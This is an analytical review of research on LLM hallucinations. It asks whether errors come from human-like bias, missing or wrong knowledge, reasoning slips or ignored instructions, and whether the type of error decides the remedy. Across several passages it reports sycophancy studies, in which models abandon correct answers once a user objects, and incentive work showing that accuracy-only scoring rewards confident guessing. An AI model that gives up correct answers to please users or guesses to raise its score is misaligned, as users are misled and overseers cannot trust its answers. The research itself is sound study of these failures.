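Studies of bias and of hallucination often fail to distinguish between biased preferences, false statements caused by bias, and false statements that only seem to be caused by bias. Two examples from *CogBias* (2026), another benchmark, help to show the differences. A model that prefers whichever of two products the prompt lists first has a biased preference but hasn't stated anything false. If a model overestimates how common a disease is because the prompt asked whether the figure was more or less than 80%, anchoring has caused a false statement. If the model would have given the same wrong figure without the 80%, anchoring didn't cause the error.

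The moral verdicts in Huang and Zhang's test belong with the products example, because Huang and Zhang treat none of the verdicts as correct. Haiku's arithmetic belongs with the disease example. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not separate these categories when it proposes that "systematic hallucination" mirrors human bias, but its test questions allow the distinction. It tested whether models follow a crowd both on questions every model could answer, such as which country New York is in, and on questions nobody could, such as the weather on a day in 2027. Following the crowd produces a clear falsehood only on the first kind of question.

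To show that a bias caused a false statement, a researcher has to show that the model answers correctly without the biasing factor. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) meets this requirement by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, then counting how many of them the model gets wrong once a user states a wrong opinion.

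Nobody has applied such a test to a representative sample of hallucinations, so the share due to bias is unknown. It depends on how people use the model as well as on how easily it gives way. Suppose that a fraction *f* of questions contain a misleading suggestion, that the model errs on a fraction $e_1$ of those and $e_0$ of the rest, and that the two groups are equally hard. The share of all errors that suggestions cause is then

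$$\frac{f(e_1-e_0)}{f e_1+(1-f)e_0}$$

If one question in ten is misleading and the error rate on those questions rises from 20% to 50%, suggestion accounts for 13% of all errors. If half of all questions are misleading, it accounts for 43%. The first case seems closer to ordinary use, but that is a guess.

Biases could also operate without a misleading prompt, as in the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues identified, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago. These made up 16% of the errors they sorted for Llama 3 8B. That share is a rough upper limit for this kind of bias in that model, because relying on an association isn't itself a bias. On this evidence, bias probably explains a minority of false answers to plain factual questions. It could explain most false answers in a long argument with a mistaken user.

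### Imitation or a shared solution

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists imitation of human text as one of three root causes of these biases. A rival explanation is that people and models face similar problems and settle on similar shortcuts. Grzankowski and colleagues allow for this when they write that the biases suggest "at least functionally similar heuristics".

Anchoring shows how a shared shortcut could work. Someone who is unsure of an estimate *x* should move it towards any number *a* that carries information:

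$$\hat x=(1-w)\,x+w\,a,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $\sigma_a^2$ is the uncertainty of the number as a clue to the answer. In the budget example, moving from 40% towards 87% and stopping at 56% implies a weight *w* of about 0.34. A random number should have a weight of zero. But numbers in real questions are often informative, so a person or a model could learn to give them weight and then do the same with random numbers.

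Itzhak and colleagues' result can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because pretraining supplies both the biased text and the statistical patterns. Their belief-bias scores are a problem for simple versions of either explanation, since two models trained on human text went in opposite directions. Base models' ranking of sources also fits both, because professors are right more often than unreliable people and the training text describes them that way.

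A model that treats a user's challenge as evidence should keep the answers it holds firmly. Consistent with this, Huang and Zhang found much larger effects on moral stories where a model's own verdicts were divided. But on factual questions, Yao and colleagues found that most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones when the objection named an alternative. This pattern looks more like a trained habit of agreeing than a copied human bias or a sensible use of evidence.

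A training experiment could test whether models show anchoring because they imitate human answers or because they learn the same shortcut as people. Researchers could train small models on artificial text that contains no human judgements. The numbers in the text's questions would be useful clues to the answers for some models and random for others. If only the models trained with useful numbers showed anchoring, imitation couldn't be the cause. Researchers could then add human-style answers that show the bias, lack it, or reverse it. If the models' bias followed those answers even when the numbers were random, imitation would be enough to produce it.

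## Does knowing the type tell you the remedy?

Labeling errors consistently by type helps engineers choose a remedy only if three conditions hold. Errors of different types must respond differently to the same remedy, engineers must be able to identify the type before they choose a remedy, and choosing by type must work better than applying the single best remedy to every error.

The last condition has a simple form. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of questions of type *k*, and let $g_{rk}$ be the number of percentage points by which remedy *r* lowers the error rate on those questions. If engineers always identify the type correctly, the advantage of choosing by type is

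$$\sum_k \pi_k \max_r g_{rk}-\max_r \sum_k \pi_k g_{rk}$$

Knowing a hallucination's type helps in choosing a remedy unless one remedy is best for every type. Mistakes in identifying the type reduce this benefit, and with enough of them, choosing by type works worse than using the best overall remedy for every hallucination.

### A benchmark sorted by cause

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for finding out which part of a model's work fails. The researchers argue that most benchmarks mix skills, so a wrong answer could come from a missing fact, a slip in reasoning or an ignored instruction. They wrote or selected each of their 9,448 questions, across 65 sub-tasks, to test for only one of these failures.

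| Category | Definition | Typical questions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | The weights store wrong or outdated information | Common misconceptions, people who share a name | 1,933 |
| Knowledge missing | The weights lack the information needed | Recent news, invented subjects, private information, specialist fields | 2,078 |
| Reasoning error | The model has the facts but combines them wrongly | Mathematics, code, logic, summaries | 2,995 |
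| Instruction-following error | The model has the knowledge and the reasoning ability but breaks an explicit rule | Limits on length, language or format | 2,442 |

Wu and colleagues started with 33,334 candidate questions. Language models put these into a standard form, looked for supporting evidence, assigned each question to one category and scored its quality. Eighty experts then reviewed the remaining questions, in separate panels for knowledge and for reasoning and instructions.

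Each question therefore has a category before any model answers it, but a model can get the question wrong for some other reason. For example, the questions about common misconceptions count as tests of wrong stored knowledge, but a model that stored neither the misconception nor the truth would fail them for lack of knowledge. The right category also depends on the model. News from March to November 2025 was missing from the training data of most of the models tested, but a model trained in 2026 has probably seen it.

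The benchmark also uses "hallucination" very broadly. Wu and colleagues convert every result to a score out of 100 and define the hallucination rate as 100 minus that score. Gemini 3 Pro solved 57% of the mathematics problems, more than any other model, so its hallucination rate in mathematics is 43%. A reply that is too long also raises the hallucination rate, even if every sentence in it is true.

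The 24 models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores reflect only models from that period. The table shows the three leading developers' best models and one small open model.

| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning error | Instruction-following error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
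| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% | 29.4% |

None of the 24 models was best in every category. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate for knowledge errors, GPT-5.2 for missing knowledge, and Gemini 3 Pro for the other two. The average hides these differences, which is a good reason to report the categories separately. Many of the missing-knowledge questions test whether a model recognises that it can't know something, so the low rates in this category don't mean that the models knew the answers. On questions about invented subjects, most models scored close to 100%.

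### Three treatments on one small model

Wu and colleagues tested whether remedies affect the categories differently. They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and one worked example in the prompt. They then changed the number of examples, switched to the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions, or trained the base model on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. For reasoning, they report results only for the 559 mathematics questions. The table gives the starting rate and the change in percentage points; negative changes are improvements.

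| Category | Starting rate | No examples | Three examples | Instruction tuning | Reasoning tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 43.2% | +0.7 | −0.1 | −4.5 | +23.9 |
| Knowledge missing | 12.0% | +1.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +17.6 |
| Instruction-following error | 35.3% | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +26.6 |
| Reasoning error (mathematics) | 95.0% | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −5.9 |

Extra examples made almost no difference. Instruction tuning helped most with knowledge errors but did not help with mathematics, where the 0.2-point change amounts to one question. Reasoning tuning raised the number of mathematics problems solved from 28 to 61 but made everything else much worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that each remedy strengthens some parts of a model's work and weakens others.

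The categories clearly responded differently to the same treatment, as the theory requires, but it is less clear how much this proves. Training on a narrow set of mathematics solutions unsurprisingly improved mathematics, and the damage elsewhere may mean only that this training run harmed the model. Developers normally use much more varied material to train for reasoning. Several of the larger models in the benchmark reason before they answer, and they don't show losses this large. A result from one model with 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about them.

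The treatments also leave out the most obvious remedies for these categories. In reviewing earlier work, Wu and colleagues match memory failures with retrieval, reasoning failures with step-by-step prompting, and instruction failures with tighter prompts and checks on the finished answer. They did not test retrieval on missing knowledge. The closest result is from Kim and colleagues, who found that methods using outside knowledge helped with confabulations but corrected semantic illusions even more often. For instruction failures, adding Mittal's reminder sentence to an otherwise unchanged prompt raised success by only 2 to 6 points on average.

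A better argument for their categories comes from a few examples in which Wu and colleagues examined which words a model attended to. When the prompt contained evidence against a wrong fact in the weights, the model spread its attention thinly and kept to the stored fact. When the weights lacked the fact and the prompt was misleading, the model concentrated its attention on the misleading words. If this pattern is general, the two kinds of error need opposite treatment, because making a model rely more on its prompt would help it correct outdated knowledge but make it easier to mislead on subjects it knows nothing about. Attention patterns in a handful of examples don't establish that, but an experimenter could test it by varying how reliable the text in the prompt is.

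### Remedies drawn from psychology

Researchers have drawn different remedies from human error. Berberette and colleagues proposed that models should check their own thinking, keep track of their sources, and begin an answer freely before becoming more disciplined. De Boer and colleagues drew comparisons with psychiatric treatment. A useful psychological classification should lead to remedies that engineers would otherwise miss, or at least show which existing remedy suits which error.

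Self-checking fails the first of these tests because both existing methods that Berberette and colleagues cite predate the psychological scheme. In one, the model reviews its draft and revises it. In the other, it questions itself to decide when to look something up.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by giving 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. All four models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers, because the first answer was sometimes right even when the second differed. Like semantic entropy, the method should catch the inconsistent errors that Tan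 and colleagues identified and miss the self-consistent ones. This prediction follows from classifying errors by the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on psychology.

Source attribution also existed before the comparison. De Boer and colleagues mention Perplexity, a search tool that cites the pages it draws on. People have to infer where a memory came from, whereas a tool that retrieves a page can record its address. Ranjan and colleagues found that models are often poor at judging sources for themselves, which is a reason to have software record sources instead of training a model to imitate human source monitoring. A citation still doesn't guarantee that the model has read the page correctly.

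Varying the temperature during an answer is the proposal that draws most on psychology. Berberette and colleagues note that people often generate many ideas before narrowing them down. They suggest starting an answer at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and lowering it as the answer proceeds. They expect this to reduce contradictions while preserving creativity, but report no experiment.

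There is good reason to doubt that starting at a high temperature and then lowering it would make factual answers more accurate. The first few words of an answer often determine its claim. If the temperature is highest when the model chooses between "Canberra" and "Sydney", the model is more likely to pick the wrong city, and the lower temperature afterwards will help it write a coherent paragraph about Sydney. People who brainstorm can discard a bad idea, but a model that generates one answer from left to right has to continue from what it has written. Generating several complete answers and then choosing among them, as engineers already do, would be closer to the human process.

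De Boer and colleagues start from reality testing, a technique in cognitive-behavioural therapy. A patient who hears voices learns to ask whether the experience makes sense and whether other people perceive it too. They liken this technique to prompts that make a model re-examine its reasoning, to semantic entropy as a test of plausibility, and to retrieval as a check against the outside world. They also liken feedback from other people to systems in which several models criticise one another's answers. They describe the AI methods as inspired by clinical reality testing, but give no evidence that the inventors had therapy in mind, and the methods were in use before the De Boer article appeared in June 2026.

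De Boer and colleagues' lists also do little to match remedies to types. They include temperature control both for text models that confabulate and for speech recognisers that hallucinate. They include better signal processing only for speech, which makes sense, but an engineer could recommend cleaner audio without drawing on psychiatry. In people the distinction matters more. Antipsychotic drugs can reduce hallucinated voices, and de Boer and colleagues list them for hallucinations but not for confabulations. Their comparison offers no treatment that specific for a text model's errors.

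### The case for incentives

The consistency check in the 2026 experiment reduced errors, but a developer who looked only at the percentage of correct answers would reject it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring models this way is the main reason hallucination persists. If they are right, changing how developers score models matters more than sorting errors into finer types.

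Their argument starts with the base model, before fine-tuning. They compare generating a true statement with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or false. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid and half are false, and that someone uses the model's own probabilities to classify them. Then

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates false statements, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate as a classifier. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly produce, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are and is usually small for a base model. Each person has one correct birthday and about 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is small. If the model can't distinguish correct birthdays from wrong ones, its classification error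 is close to one half, and nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

A base model can make factual errors even if its training data contain no mistakes. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

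Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers test models discourages this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests such a reply could still score lower than a fair answer containing minor hallucinations.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each reliably answers 60 correctly. On the other 40, one model always guesses and is right a quarter of the time, while the other declines. The table shows their scores when a correct answer earns one point and declining earns nothing.

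| Penalty for a wrong answer | The model that guesses | The model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

With no penalty, guessing wins even though it produces 30 false statements. In general, if the penalty is *L* and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns an average of $p-(1-p)L$. This is positive only when

$$p>t,\qquad t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

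so a penalty of 3 makes it worth answering only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

Two real models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues recommend that existing benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decline when the penalty is too high to justify a guess.

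This argument applies whatever caused the model's uncertainty. Accuracy scoring rewards a guess whether the model is unsure because the training data lacked a fact, because the data contained two versions of it, or because a search found nothing useful.

### Where incentives run out

Changing the benchmarks would not remove every incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that models trained to predict human ratings learn the raters' preference for confident answers. Developers would therefore also have to change what they reward in training.

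*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models received a reward for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between answering correctly and avoiding errors.

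Merely stating the scoring rule seems to do much less. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) at different stages of fine-tuning, using prompts with a confidence threshold of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. A model that follows the rule should decline more questions when the threshold rises. But raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 points with the added line, where there was little room for an increase, and by 5.5 points without it.

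The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because they barely took the threshold into account even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it. Larger models may do better. Moon recounts that the four frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

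These results are evidence against stating the rule as a quick fix, but weaker evidence against the argument about incentives, because nobody had trained the small models to follow such a rule. Moon did train a model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only above thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but over 93% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model decline more consistently, but the length instruction still undid this. A Qwen model trained on two thresholds did somewhat better at 75%, so the method doesn't fail everywhere.

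Moon also had software, rather than the model, decide whether to give an answer. The software asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a realistic probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. As the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the share of questions answered fell, as it should, from 46% to 4%. At 50%, this method scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions. But when Moon set the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects, the method scored worse at 75% than declining every question. A model's judgement of its own answers can be useful, but someone has to calibrate it on questions like the ones it will face.

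More fundamentally, penalties work only on errors that the model can recognise as doubtful. If a model is 95% confident in a false answer, it should still give that answer under any of these thresholds. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline to answer, the training worked far better on errors that didn't rest on an association with the subject than on errors that did. This is some of the best evidence that the type of error matters for mitigation, since both types are wrong answers to the same kind of question.

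How well a remedy works can also depend on the type of evidence available. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a system that combines an instruction to decline with a mechanism that enforces it. In a small test on three OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, the system reduced hallucination to between 0% and 4%. The instruction alone had already eliminated hallucination in the two newer models, but it also made them decline 10% of questions they could have answered. The errors left in the oldest model occurred where pieces of evidence conflicted, a situation in which a rule about missing evidence gives little guidance.

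A model that declines a question still hasn't answered it correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. More reasoning would not have helped when they asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, for which V3 gave three different wrong dates. A penalty for wrong answers could lead V3 to decline both questions, but to answer them it needs better reasoning for the first and a source for the second. Kalai and colleagues' theory distinguishes these cases, along with errors copied from bad training data and problems too hard for any computer, so it complements a classification by cause more than it replaces one.

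Some researchers think no remedy could be complete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that developers should aim to manage and disclose errors. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as hallucination. By that definition, saying "I don't know" when an answer exists would presumably be a hallucination too, but Kalai and colleagues treat it as how a model avoids hallucinating. The proof therefore shows that a model can't get everything right, but it doesn't show how often a model must state something false.

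### Choosing a remedy by type

The results for Llama 3.1 8B give a rough idea of what choosing a remedy by type could achieve. If the four categories are equally common and the mathematics questions count as the reasoning category, instruction tuning, the best single treatment, lowers the average error rate by about 1.5 points. Sending mathematics questions to the reasoning-tuned version and everything else to the instruction-tuned version lowers it by about 3.0 points.

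That calculation assumes that the software never confuses the categories. The reasoning-tuned version did so badly on non-mathematical questions that sending it about 8% of them by mistake would erase the whole advantage. Mathematics problems are easy to recognise, so the software could probably stay below that figure. But it would be sorting questions by subject, which is possible without any theory of hallucination.

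Most types of error are harder to identify in time. The test by Kim and colleagues can tell a semantic illusion from a confabulation, but it requires the correct answer, and a user who already has that doesn't need a remedy. The search for causes by Ravichander and colleagues requires the training data. Software could instead look for signs it can detect without knowing the correct answer. If a prompt includes a document, the software can compare the model's answer with it. If a question concerns events after the model's training ended, the software can search the web. If the model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, the software can let it reason for longer or look the matter up.

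Constant answers are the difficult case, because they may be right or wrong. Kim and colleagues' low correction rates for confabulations suggest that asking again would correct few of the wrong ones. Using search to check every constant answer would catch more errors, but many of the answers checked would already be right. It may then make sense to use search for everything important, which is a single remedy for all types.

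A fair trial would compare a system that chooses a remedy by type of hallucination with the best single remedy, on the same questions. Both should get the same amount of computation, because a system with several remedies often uses more per question. The trial should also include ordinary questions that the model already answers correctly, since a remedy that corrects one in ten wrong answers but spoils one in twenty right ones may do harm overall if most answers start out right.

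Developers can also use types to describe what their models get wrong. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, OpenAI uses one broad definition, "plausible but false statements generated by language models". It reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but does not divide the errors by cause. The overall result is enough to show progress, but a customer who wants summaries of contracts needs different information from one who wants answers about obscure people. The most useful breakdown in the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini was simpler than any of the classifications. It gave the shares of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.
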